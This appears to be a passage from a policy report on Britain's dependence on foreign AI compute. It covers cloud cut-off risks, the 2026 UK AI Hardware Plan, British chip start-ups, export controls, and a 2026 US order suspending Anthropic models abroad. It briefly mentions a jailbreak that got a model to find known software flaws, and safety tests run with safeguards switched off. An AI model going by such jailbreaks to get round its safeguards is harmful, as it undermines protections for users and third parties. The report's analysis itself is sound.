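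The rest of the sequence is inferred from how cloud systems generally work. Blocking the account might not stop the training run immediately, since running programs do not need fresh authorisation at every step. The provider could also stop the run with a command. Either way, the institute could no longer sign in to collect its data or the partly trained weights, and would lose any it had not copied elsewhere. The CMA documented fees and technical obstacles that make moving to another provider hard even for customers with working accounts.

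Having the servers in Britain would not help much at this point. If ministers took over the building, the machines would still accept commands only from the provider's control plane, and the provider would probably have encrypted their storage. Engineers might be able to erase the servers and install other software, but they would need to replace the control plane and perhaps the low-level code that starts each machine. That could take months, if it worked at all. The institute's data would still be unreadable without the keys.

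All of this could begin within minutes of the provider's decision. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, contrasts AI services with physical goods such as vaccines, because a supplier can disrupt AI services "remotely and instantly". Britain would keep the vaccines already in its warehouses if another country banned exports, but it cannot stockpile rented computing.

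An institute that had copies of its data could move its next project to a British provider. If Microsoft and AWS both withdrew, however, the whole country could not do the same, because the two companies' customers would be seeking replacements for most of the market's basic cloud computing at once.

A national cut-off is much less likely, partly because the companies involved would immediately lose British revenue and give every other foreign customer a reason to leave. Matthias Bauer of the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank, told reporters that he was "highly sceptical" that the Trump administration would use such a kill switch against Europe or Britain. His argument is weaker for a single person or institution, since Washington has already cut off individual ICC officials and accepted the consequences, which were small.

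### Sovereign clouds and the CLOUD Act

American providers sell several products to customers with these worries. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes a range from private clouds in a government's own data centre, through software controls on an ordinary public cloud, to cloud regions that are physically and logically separate. AWS plans to spend €7.8 billion on a separate region of this kind in Europe.

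Software controls on a public cloud would do little for the institute, because the same company would still run the control plane. A separate region with its own control plane, run by British staff, could do more, because headquarters in Seattle could not simply block an account. But US law would still apply to the parent company, which could order the British subsidiary to comply or stop sending it software updates. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI and found that they can increase local control, but often rearrange a country's dependence instead of removing it.

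Much of the argument over these products is about US access to customers' data, which is a separate risk from losing the service. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when the data is stored abroad. Microsoft France's legal director told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. The Act does not authorise anyone to switch off a service. A customer could remove most of the risk to its data by encrypting its files with keys that only it held, but it could still suddenly lose access to the accelerators.

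### Cutting off Isambard-AI

The University of Bristol controls who can use Isambard-AI. If the US government ordered Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise to stop dealing with the university, the machine should still be running the next morning. University staff could create accounts, schedule jobs and read the stored data without asking either company. This is an inference from how universities run such machines and from the fact that data centre GPUs do not normally need to contact their manufacturer to start.

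Software would be the first problem. BIS controls software keys, and S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* warns that vendors can suspend or revoke licences, including when a government compels them to. It is not known which parts of Isambard-AI have licences that expire. Losing a management tool would be inconvenient if staff could replace it with open-source software, but losing one that the cooling or storage system needed could shut down part of the machine.

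Without security fixes from suppliers, the University of Bristol might have to restrict outside connections to Isambard-AI, which researchers across Britain use remotely. Existing programs would still run, but new versions of tools such as PyTorch would eventually require drivers that the university could not get, so researchers would find it harder to use the latest methods.

Hardware would wear out more gradually. If, for illustration, 5% of the working modules failed permanently each year and the university had no spares, about 4,670 of the original 5,448 would be left after three years and 4,220 after five. Staff could slow the decline by taking parts from broken servers. A failed pump or network switch would be harder to deal with, because it can disable many working modules.

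The United States could also declare that further use of the machine would break its export rules. It would enforce this mainly by refusing the university its next machine, and Britain would be most vulnerable to that refusal.

Public supercomputers age quickly. ARCHER2 fell from 28th in the world in November 2022 to 79th in the 2025 list, in which Isambard-AI came 11th, according to ITPro's *Can the UK achieve AI sovereignty?*. Isambard-AI will fall too. The government plans to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030, almost entirely with accelerators it has yet to receive, so an American refusal to deliver them would deprive British researchers of far more computing power than the loss of Isambard-AI would.

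## June 2026: the UK AI Hardware Plan and its attempt to buy British chips

In June 2026 the British government decided to spend part of the budget for its next AIRR supercomputer on new kinds of chip, hoping British companies would design them. The purchase is the largest new measure in the UK AI Hardware Plan, which Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, launched on 8 June with a headline figure of £1.1 billion. By early December the government had apparently not named a supplier for the first chips, and the two best-funded British candidates were still developing their chips.

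### What the £1.1 billion consists of

The plan's funding totals £1,118 million, counting each pound once. Adding up all the announced figures gives a higher total, because ministers announced some sums both separately and as part of larger ones.

| Item | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| New AIRR supercomputer | £750 million | £400 million for specialised chips; £350 million for established vendors' hardware and the data centre |
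| AI hardware innovation | £120 million | At least £20 million for a laboratory that tests new chips |
| Hardware security research | £18 million | Work on flaws in how chips protect memory |
| Skills | £80 million | Bursaries, schools outreach and doctoral training |
| Playground Global fund | Up to £150 million | An investment by the state-owned British Business Bank |

Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* reports that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, presented the £400 million of chip purchases in a speech on the day of the launch. The purchases are part of the £750 million. The Edinburgh supercomputer, which also costs £750 million, is a separate project, as is the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which has bought shares in British start-ups since April 2026.

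Much of the money was not new. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) acknowledged in *A decisive shift to power British AI* that only £45 million of the skills money was new. Ministers had already promised £100 million of the chip purchases. The £750 million probably comes out of the more than £1 billion that the Compute Roadmap set aside for the AIRR in 2025. The British Business Bank's £150 million is an investment in a fund run by the Silicon Valley firm Playground Global, and the bank hopes to recover it. In June the investment still depended on due diligence.

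The skills programme is small compared with the shortage it addresses. The UK government expects the semiconductor industry to be short of 10,400 workers by 2030. It plans 1,200 undergraduate bursaries over three academic years and extra support for 500 doctoral students. Even if this support reached 1,700 different people and all of them joined the industry, they would fill about a sixth of the gap.

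### Paying for a chip that does not exist yet

The first £150 million of chip purchases is an advance market commitment, a promise made before a product exists to buy it if it passes an agreed test. Suppose a start-up needs another £100 million to finish a chip, and its investors worry that the chip may not work and that nobody will buy it even if it does. A £150 million government order removes much of the second worry but leaves the technical risk with the investors. If the chip fails the test, the government pays nothing, whereas it could not recover a research grant.

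Economists developed the method for vaccines. In 2009 Britain and other donors committed $1.5 billion to get drug companies to supply pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries, and any company whose vaccine met the standard could claim a share. The chip scheme is closer to Britain's Covid vaccine orders, in which ministers chose suppliers before taking delivery. Kendall's department would pay for chips that met set performance standards, according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*. Kendall admitted that the original £100 million "sounds small compared to the billions being spent" in America and China.

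The outcome depends heavily on how officials write the test. If it measures only speed, the government may have to buy a fast chip that costs too much to run. If it is too easy to pass, researchers will get a poor machine. The state also has a financial interest in who wins the order, because the Sovereign AI Fund bought shares in two obvious candidates, Olix in July and Fractile in November.

The government had planned to choose the winner in the summer of 2026. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to organisations that might host the supercomputer, still described the award as pending on 29 July. On 11 November the Cabinet Office announced the state's investment in Fractile in *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, which did not mention any order for chips. On 2 December it awarded contracts to two British AI companies, Arondite and Doubleword, but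 neither contract is for chips. Both came from a £180 million research programme described in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*.

A change of government may have contributed to the delay. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that Burnham's new administration moved to disband DSIT in July, and that members of the House of Lords pressed it to clarify its AI funding.

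### Why the first order is for inference chips

Inference means running a trained model. A chatbot handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It can process all the tokens of a question together, which keeps a chip's arithmetic circuits busy. It then writes its answer one token at a time, reading the model's weights from memory for each one. Memory speed usually limits this stage, called decoding.

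A model with 100 billion weights takes up 100 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. Two H100s could hold it, and together they could read all of it about 67 times a second. One user would therefore get at most about 67 tokens a second if the model used every weight for every token. An operator can serve many users with each pass through the weights, but this doesn't speed up any single answer. A start-up that builds a chip with much faster memory could beat a GPU at decoding without matching it at everything else.

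Software is also less of an obstacle to running models than to training them. Researchers who train models keep changing their code, and most of it relies on Nvidia's CUDA. A company that runs a finished model has far fewer routines to get working well on a new chip, and its customers don't need to know which chip it uses. Stan Boland, an investor in Fractile, made this argument in Business Weekly's *Fractile on song as ARIA awards £5m to AI chip design pioneer*, saying that the "huge CUDA lock" was in training and that Graphcore had never overcome it.

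Nvidia is pursuing the same opportunity. In December 2025 it licensed the technology of Groq, an American start-up whose inference chips keep a model's weights in memory on the processor, and hired Groq's leaders. The deal was reportedly worth about $20 billion, around 100 times the British commitment.

### What the British companies are making

Only some of the companies that ministers mention are designing a substitute for an imported accelerator.

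| Company | Product | Stage in late 2026 | Could replace an imported accelerator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olix | Chips for decoding | First customers due in the second half of 2027 | Yes, for part of inference |
| Fractile | Inference chips and systems | In development | Yes, for inference |
| Lumai | Processors that calculate with light | In development | Yes, for inference |
| Oriole Networks | Optical networks between chips | Wider rollout planned for 2027 | No |
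| Salience Labs | Optical switches for data centres | In development | No |
| Arm | CPUs | In production | No |

Olix, founded in London in 2024, plans to store models in SRAM, a very fast memory built into the processor. SRAM takes up a lot of space, so each chip holds little. If an Olix chip held about 0.9 gigabytes, as Graphcore's last chip did, a 100-gigabyte model would fill about 110 chips. Olix hopes to avoid Graphcore's loss of speed on large models by connecting its chips with light, and claims it can link up to 10,000 of them, according to Eastern Eye's *British AI chip startup lands £231m funding in a market dominated by* (2026).

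Olix says its first chip, DX-1, delivers more than 10,000 tokens per second to each user. For a 100-gigabyte model that used all its weights for every token, this would require reading 1,000 terabytes per second, about as much as 300 H100s can read together. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which makes the figure less demanding. But according to Verdict's *UK chip startup OLIX lands $312m to scale frontier inference*, Olix was still raising money to complete DX-1 when it gave this number, so it is best read as a design target.

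Fractile, based in London and Bristol, has published less about its product. It has received £5 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of risky research. Data Phoenix's *Fractile received a 5m award from the UK's Advanced Research Invention Agency* describes the project as a test of analogue multiplication inside memory. In such a design, each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical property. The current through the cell represents the weight multiplied by an input, and currents that meet on the same wire add up. This saves the energy of moving weights around, but electrical noise makes the results less exact. Fractile's commercial chips may not work this way.

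Investors are enthusiastic about Fractile, though the money it has raised is not evidence of how fast its chips will run. It raised $220 million in May 2026 to finish its first chips and expand in Britain, America and Taiwan, according to Verdict's *Fractile raises $220m funding*. In November it raised more than £500 million at a valuation of over £5 billion.

Lumai, a University of Oxford spin-out, uses beams of light to multiply numbers. The brightness of a beam represents a number, a pattern in its path dims it according to a weight, and a sensor adds up the beams that reach it. The multiplication takes little energy, but converting data into light and back takes some, and small errors in brightness become errors in the answer. The UK government says Lumai's technology is faster and more energy-efficient than ordinary silicon, but its plan includes no measurements to support this.

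Oriole Networks and Salience Labs work on moving data between chips. Oriole is working with AMD on what DSIT calls the first large-scale AI system to do this with light instead of electrical signals. The product could make a British data centre more efficient, but the data centre would still need accelerators, which in this case would come from AMD.

Arm, which has sold chip designs since 1990, is now producing its own chip for the first time. The UK government describes it as a CPU for agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks in many steps. An AI agent spends much of its time running ordinary programs and searching files, which is work for a CPU, but the chip does not reduce Britain's need for GPUs. Selling finished chips could bring Arm far more money per processor than licensing a design, although it will compete with some of its customers.

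The Scaling Inference Lab, which ARIA set up and CommonAI runs, may provide better evidence about all these products. IT Brief UK's *CommonAI wins GBP £16m grant for new AI inference lab* (2026) reports that the lab will operate inside working data centres. Companies can test their chips there on real models, and the results would be more useful to a buyer than a manufacturer's forecast.

### Where the chips would go

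The new supercomputer will mix several kinds of chip. DSIT wants a core of general-purpose hardware from established vendors, probably Nvidia or AMD, with modules of specialised inference chips around it. For example, a GPU might process a user's question and an Olix chip might generate the answer. Callosum, a London start-up that received the Sovereign AI Fund's first investment, is developing the software needed to divide work between the chips.

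The first part of the machine is due to start in early 2028 and the rest in the financial year 2029/30. If Olix supplied its first customers at the end of 2027, it would have only weeks to spare before the first part starts. New chips often come back from the foundry with faults, and correcting a fault can take months.

The plan does not require the specialised chips to be British, as Raconteur's *UK AI funding* points out. Ministers say that they "want" British designs in the machine and that British companies are well placed to win. They may be cautious because Britain belongs to a World Trade Organization agreement that limits how far governments can favour domestic suppliers. If an American start-up offered the best chip, the government could end up spending its £400 million on more imports.

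Even an order made up entirely of British chips would cover only a small part of the country's needs. The finished machine will use 20 to 30 megawatts, including its conventional core, while the 120,000 chips Nvidia has pledged would need about 260 megawatts.

The plan also offers British firms a chance to sell to the wider public sector, which spends about £1 billion a year on cloud services. Departments mostly buy these separately, and a new National Cloud Infrastructure Programme is meant to combine their purchases. DCMS's *Launch of new National Cloud Infrastructure Programme*, published on 2 December 2026, gives late 2027 as the expected date for its first stage. A cloud company that wins a contract could still choose Nvidia's chips.

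### The foreign parts of a British chip

The start-ups will have to pay a foreign foundry, probably TSMC, to make their chips, and compete with much larger customers for its capacity. CNAS (2026) found that AI companies consistently named chip manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck in their expansion. The UK Semiconductor Centre, a government-backed body, is to build a network of foundry partners for British firms. The network could help a start-up get its first order accepted, but it would give Britain no authority over the factory.

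Olix's design avoids two other shortages because it needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor the advanced packaging that attaches this memory to the processor. However, it needs more processors to hold the same model, and so more production from the foundry. Using more processors to avoid the memory makes sense if memory is scarcer, but both still come from abroad.

Chip designers also depend on American software. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German group Siemens, whose chip-design business is based in the United States, sell most of the programs that engineers use to lay out and check advanced chips. In May 2025 BIS told all three that they needed licences to supply this software to China, then withdrew the requirement in early July. The episode showed how quickly the US government can interrupt a chip designer's work, although Britain was not the target. The plan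 promises small British firms better access to these programs but does not propose a British replacement.

### Two sets of export rules

The foreign direct product rule would bring the most powerful British chips under the EAR. BIS's notes to code 3A090 list in-memory processors among the chips it covers, so an unusual design would not exempt a chip. A chip built for decoding might need little arithmetic and stay below a TPP of 4,800, but it could still exceed the performance density limit. For example, a 600-square-millimetre chip that did 250 trillion 16-bit operations per second would have a TPP of 4,000 and a density of about 6.7, above the 5.92 at which the strictest controls begin. A chip designed for data centres would not qualify for the consumer chip exemption.

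A British company could still sell the chip to a British university, but it would need an American licence to sell to China and possibly to some Gulf customers. Start-ups need large sales to recover the cost of a design, so losing these markets could hurt them more than it hurts Nvidia.

Britain also has its own export controls. The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) licenses goods on the British control list. It can also require a licence for unlisted goods if they may be for military use in an embargoed country, and China has counted as one since 2022. In the plan, the UK government says ECJU is working with chip designers on licences that suit their businesses and will advise start-ups on applications. This is useful for a small company without an export lawyer, but ECJU cannot grant an American licence, so a single sale to the Gulf could need approval from both the British and American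 governments.

### How much £400 million can buy

The consultancy International Business Strategies has estimated that designing a complex 5-nanometre chip, including its software, costs about $540 million, or about £400 million at mid-2026 exchange rates. Start-ups with a simpler design can spend much less. But the government's £400 million is for finished hardware, and most of it will go on making and installing the chips, leaving only the supplier's profit to pay for the next design.

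Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and development in its financial year to January 2025. At that rate, it spends as much as the advance market commitment in less than six days and as much as the entire Hardware Plan in about six weeks. Its research covers networking, software and many other products besides accelerators, so a specialised rival does not have to match the total.

The £150 million commitment is also small compared with the more than £1 billion that Olix and Fractile together raised in 2026, an undisclosed part of which came from the state. The start-ups therefore probably need customers and users from the government more than they need money. A large public order, which Graphcore never got, would give them a well-known first customer and thousands of researchers who would find faults in the chips and write software for them.

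DSIT's far larger ambition is for Britain to win 5% of a world market that the department expects to reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s. That would bring in $50 billion a year, more than twelve times Arm's revenue of about $4 billion in its financial year to March 2025. None of the plan's programmes is large enough to make this likely, and the figure is more useful as an illustration of the market's size than as a forecast.

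### Strength in some layers

In response to these comparisons, the government says it never set out to be self-sufficient. Asked in April 2026 whether ministers would increase domestic production of silicon chips, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, agreed that chips were vital to national security but pointed to their "complexity and variety", according to Parallel Parliament's *Microprocessors* (2026). According to Hazell, Narayan told London Tech Week that sovereignty meant having enough leverage to make one's own choices, without owning every layer of the technology. When the state invested in Olix, the minister said in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* that "countries that build chips will build leverage."

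This aim is hard to meet because a country gains leverage from a product only if foreign customers would struggle without it, as chipmakers would without ASML's lithography machines. Arm comes closest among British companies, although its customers already have its designs and its majority owner is Japanese. Oriole could become important if AMD built future systems around Oriole's networks. Olix and Fractile will have no leverage until they have chips that buyers cannot easily replace with Nvidia's.

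Britain would also have to keep control of any company that succeeded. *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* (Stan, 2026) links the government's chip purchases to the loss of two British chip companies, Graphcore to SoftBank and Alphawave to the American company Qualcomm. Fractile's backers already include CapitalG, owned by Google's parent company, and the new state-backed fund has an American manager. Such investors often make their money by selling companies to larger ones. Ministers can block a sale on security grounds under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, but if they did so often, investors might pay less for British chip companies or ask founders to set up in America instead.

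## June to autumn 2026: a US order withdraws AI models from allies, and Britain argues about dependence

On 12 June 2026, four days after British ministers launched the hardware plan, the US government used export law to order Anthropic to stop providing its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreigner without a licence. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and British users could not get Fable 5 back until 1 July. Every AI chip in Britain kept working, but the order gave people already arguing about dependence on American technology an example of the US cutting off access without, at first, exempting its allies.

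### From 12 June to 1 July

The order reached Anthropic on a Friday at 5:21 p.m. in Washington (10:21 p.m. in London). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses that had built the new ones into their work saw tasks stop halfway.

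Officials did not explain their security concern in the letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, known software flaws, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, but the government had published no criteria for such a decision, so outsiders could not judge which side was right.

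Before the order, PoliticsHome asked whether American technology companies could act independently of their government in a case like this. Anthropic publicly objected to the order but complied the same day.

The Commerce Department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, the more specialised model. Mythos 5 was otherwise available only to approved American institutions. On 1 July international customers regained access to Fable 5, with tighter safeguards.

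A second restriction began before the first had ended. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to about twenty partners that the US government had cleared. The Commerce Department approved a general release on 8 July and OpenAI released the models to everyone the next day, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026), a newsletter on British technology policy. OpenAI said that it had limited access at the government's request and that this should not become the long-term default. This restriction is weaker evidence of a danger to allies than the first, because British customers lost nothing they already had and most American companies also had to wait.

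### The legal basis

The US government acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the EAR. The diffusion rule's control on model weights did not cover use over the internet, and BIS was not enforcing it, so the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. The letter required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models to a foreign person anywhere in the world.

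Those terms don't fit a hosted model well. When someone in Leeds asks Fable 5 a question, the question goes to a data centre and an answer comes back, but the model's weights stay where they are. BIS had held since 2009 that customers who used computing power in this way received no export. Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski said the US had never before enforced export controls against access to a running model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig also called this an escalation in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

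The EAR already treated the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. This probably explains how an export order could apply to foreigners inside the United States, such as an engineer in San Francisco. Anthropic complied at once, so it is unclear whether a court would have accepted the same reasoning for a customer's questions and answers.

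The choice of instrument mattered more to Britain than the doctrine, because an is-informed letter can override the country's place in group A:5. This one applied to British and Brazilian customers in the same way.

### Hosted models, rented chips and owned chips

Anthropic could withdraw the models quickly in June because they were on servers it already controlled, so it only had to change settings. The effects of a similar order about chips would vary greatly depending on who ran them.

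| What a British user relies on | Who can stop it | Likely effect of a US order |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model such as Fable 5 | The model's developer | Access ends within hours |
| Accelerators rented from an American cloud company in Britain | The cloud company, through its control plane | Access ends within hours, though the chips stay in Britain |
| Accelerators that a British university owns and runs | Nobody outside, in the short term | The machine keeps running but loses updates and spare parts |
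| Accelerators on order | The supplier | They do not arrive |
| A model whose weights the user has downloaded | Nobody outside | The model keeps running but falls behind newer ones |

The June order is therefore good evidence that the US government will act suddenly and without exempting allies. A letter to Nvidia could stop the next delivery to Bristol just as abruptly, but the order gives no reason to think the United States can switch off Isambard-AI.

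Sovereign compute protects users only if they also have a model to run on it, so owning more chips would not have helped British users in June either. The University of Bristol could not have run Fable 5 on Isambard-AI, because Anthropic does not release the model's weights.

In practice that means an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced one of the largest, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up 2,800 gigabytes at 8 bits each. They would fill the memory of 35 H100s, and running the model would take about 40, so a machine the size of Isambard-AI could run more than 100 copies at once.

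Kimi K3 was weaker than the models British users had lost, at least in computer security. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and its American counterpart tested it on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside a web browser. Kimi K3 never got its own code to run, which is the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. On a simulated company network, it completed an attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have seen that performance. The tests are also weak evidence of how far Kimi K3 lagged at everyday work.

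### Leverage through being indispensable

Six weeks before the order, Liz Kendall set out the government's position in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at the defence think tank RUSI (Kendall, 2026). She said that Britain would keep using the best foreign technology while reducing its worst dependencies, and that sovereignty did not mean isolation or making everything at home. To have "true leverage", she said, Britain had to become "an indispensable partner" that other countries would find hard to replace, which would take more support for British AI companies and closer work with other middle powers. She added that none of this should weaken ties with the United States, because "stronger nations make for better allies".

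Narayan had defined sovereignty more exactly in February, telling Parliament's human rights committee that it meant having enough leverage to ensure "ongoing access to critical inputs", according to the House of Lords Library. Narayan described three steps towards it: Britain would obtain enough of those inputs, particularly chips, then buy from several suppliers to bargain better, and finally build its own.

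By Narayan's definition, Britain did not have sovereignty in June, because it lost an important input for nearly three weeks and could do nothing about it. Kendall's defenders could fairly reply that the policy was new and that the chips meant to provide leverage did not exist yet.

In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) still favoured this approach after the order. They argue that chip companies such as Fractile and Olix give Britain something to offer the United States and China in return for access to their AI. They also point to AISI, the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

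AISI's experience since then is the best available test of the idea, and the results are mixed. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but Britain still got no exemption on 12 June. In September Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. Anthropic did not let AISI examine Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. In October, after Narayan lobbied Washington, the White House reversed the policy.

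So Britain had enough influence to reverse the decision but not to prevent it. It is hard to tell how much of that influence came from AISI's expertise. Narayan partly credited a summit with King Charles III that had brought ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, the minister said that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

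### The committee's demand for a plan

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee thought leverage might not be enough. Its report *Science diplomacy* (2026), published on 7 July, used the June order to criticise the government's idea that Britain could have a sovereign capability without owning the whole technology. Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, said that without a realistic plan Britain risked "having its access cut off at the whim of its partners", according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*.

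The committee wanted ministers to define technology sovereignty, identify the weak points in supply chains, and use the results to decide what to fund and buy. It thought the previous government had left a useful framework for deciding whether Britain should own a technology, develop it with partners or simply secure access to it, but complained that ministers applied it too broadly to guide decisions. Under a more detailed version for accelerators, Britain might aim to own chip designs and the machines that run essential services, develop memory with South Korea, and secure access to TSMC's factories.

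Keir Starmer had refused to publish a list of priority technologies because it would mean "telegraphing our specific vulnerabilities to hostile actors". The committee answered that Russia and China probably knew Britain's weaknesses already, while British companies were "in the dark" about what the government wanted from them. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) reports that the committee suggested a compromise in which ministers would share the information in confidence with Parliament's intelligence committee. That could improve the government's own purchases, but start-ups would still not have the information.

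The report is more persuasive about the lack of a plan than about AI. The committee began its inquiry in April 2025 and chose to study health, quantum technology and space. It had not examined British dependence on chips in any depth, and the American restrictions came only at the end of the inquiry. Onwurah told the Commons that the order had proved "there is actually a kill switch", according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). That is true of hosted models, but it is an overstatement if applied to all American technology in Britain.

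Onwurah told MPs that the technology secretary had moved some way towards the committee's position the day before, by naming frontier models, chips and compute as areas where Britain should have sovereign capability. Those are three of the most expensive parts of AI, and naming them does not settle how much of each Britain should try to control.

### Building with other middle powers

Robert Trager and Amro Awad at Oxford doubt that Britain could reach the frontier of AI alone. They told parliamentarians in July that Britain should control the computing behind critical national functions and develop advanced AI jointly with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea. The Oxford Martin School cites CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as models for such a consortium.

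The argument for pooling rests on cost. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of the most advanced AI grows 2 to 3.5 times each year. If Britain could match the leaders for £1 billion today, matching them in four years would cost £16 billion at the lower rate and £150 billion at the higher one. Five countries sharing the bill equally could keep up for longer than one, but at the higher rate they would gain less than a year and a half.

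A consortium would also start with little computing power, because the United States and China control about 90% of what the world uses for frontier AI. It would have to buy most of its accelerators from American companies, and the EAR would apply to all of them. American rules also restrict Airbus, which needed US licences to sell airliners to Iran in 2016 because its aircraft contain American parts.

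South Korea's membership would change the bargaining, however, because its companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia needs. Britain has nothing comparable, so it would gain more from such an alliance than South Korea, which might prefer to use its leverage for itself.

### Access guarantees and open models

Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, recommend several partial protections. They say governments should negotiate guarantees of access, run models on machines they control, keep open-weight models as a hedge and pool capability with their neighbours. Governments should also develop their own experts and keep up basic cyber security. The researchers think most countries can control how they run AI but cannot keep pace with the leaders in training it.

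A guarantee would be the cheapest of these measures and perhaps the least reliable. It would have helped in June only if it had stopped the Commerce Department from including British users in an is-informed letter, or had at least required some notice. Governments seldom give up such emergency powers. Woodward and Rogoyski's own example of GPS, the American satellite navigation system, gives a reason for doubt. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. European governments, though American allies for decades, still paid for their own system, Galileo.

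Open-weight models avoid this problem because nobody can recall a file that a user has downloaded. But the leading ones come from China, whose government could stop its companies from publishing the next generation. A British hospital that relied on Kimi K3 could then keep using it but not replace it, much like the owner of Isambard-AI after an American embargo.

Most successful cyberattacks still exploit basic failings such as outdated software. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the danger of losing advanced models therefore still lies in the future. These failings also strengthen their case for spending on ordinary security first, because that spending helps regardless of what the US does.

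### The case against heavy spending

Others think Britain would waste its money by duplicating what a close ally is willing to sell. Amanda Brock, who heads OpenUK, an industry body for open technology, argues that every country should seek the best innovation for its citizens and that nobody can build a useful set of technologies without working internationally. Brock wants governments to open technology up instead of "policing where it's from", and says attacks on American companies contributed to President Trump's tariffs. OpenUK's members benefit from spending on open technology, but Brock is right about the need to work internationally, since even the most British of the planned AI chips will need a foreign foundry.

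The events of 2026 give this side some support. Both American restrictions ended within three weeks, older models remained available throughout, and no ordinary British buyer lost access to chips. Two large data centre projects stalled, partly because of electricity supply and cost. A minister with £1 billion for British computing could reasonably fund grid connections before chip design.

Brock's approach works less well against a sudden order, because open software would let a British company inspect the code on its servers but would not help it replace the chips in them.

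### The chance of a cut-off

The two sides often have different events in mind when they disagree about how likely a cut-off is. Matthias Bauer, the think-tank director who doubts that Trump would use a kill switch on Britain, was considering a deliberate attack on an ally. The US issued the June order because it was worried about what a model could do, and Britain lost access as a foreign country rather than as a target. Good relations make a deliberate attack less likely, but they offer little protection against a general order drafted in a hurry.

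Between December 2025 and September 2026 the United States suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal, withdrew two Anthropic models, delayed OpenAI's, and had companies keep new models from AISI. It reversed or relaxed all four decisions. A June 2026 executive order also set up a standing process for the government to review advanced models before release, so further delays seem likely. None of this concerned chips, and BIS has shown no sign of wanting to stop ordinary British buyers from importing them.

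British organisations should therefore plan now for short interruptions to hosted models. A long refusal to sell Britain chips looks much less likely, but it would do more damage, and a few years of good relations are not enough to rule it out.

### What Britain has that Washington wants

Kendall's strategy depends on Britain having something the United States would miss. AISI is useful to American officials and companies, but they managed without it for part of the autumn. Olix and Fractile had no product on sale by December.

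Britain matters more now as a customer. In September 2025 its government committed to spending more than $80 billion with American technology and defence companies over five years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S.–UK Tech Pact Spurs $350B in Cross-Atlantic Deals* (2025). Those companies would have good reason to lobby against a cut-off that put this spending at risk.

The US also wants Britain to drop its digital services tax, which raised £808 million in 2024–25. Trump reportedly threatened a "big tariff" in April 2026 unless Britain did so, and has since threatened tariffs of 100% on countries that introduce such taxes, Kirkwood reports. Britain could in principle offer to drop the tax in return for a written promise on chips and models. That would cost Britain more each year than the new AIRR supercomputer will cost in total, and a later US administration could abandon the promise.

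### The price of partial control

None of the British proposals would end dependence, so the question is how much protection each pound buys. The sum resembles the one for insurance:

break-even chance of a cut-off each year = annual cost ÷ loss prevented

Suppose that losing American computing for a year would cost Britain £20 billion, and that the government spends £200 million a year on protection, a little less than the annual cost of the Hardware Plan spread over five years. Spending that prevented a tenth of the loss, or £2 billion, would pay for itself only if the chance of a cut-off were at least 10% a year. If the money went to the services whose failure would do most harm, and prevented half the loss, a 2% chance would be enough. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any others. A small amount of control in the right place can be worth buying even if a cut-off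 is unlikely. The net cost is also lower if the spending produces a useful supercomputer or a profitable company.

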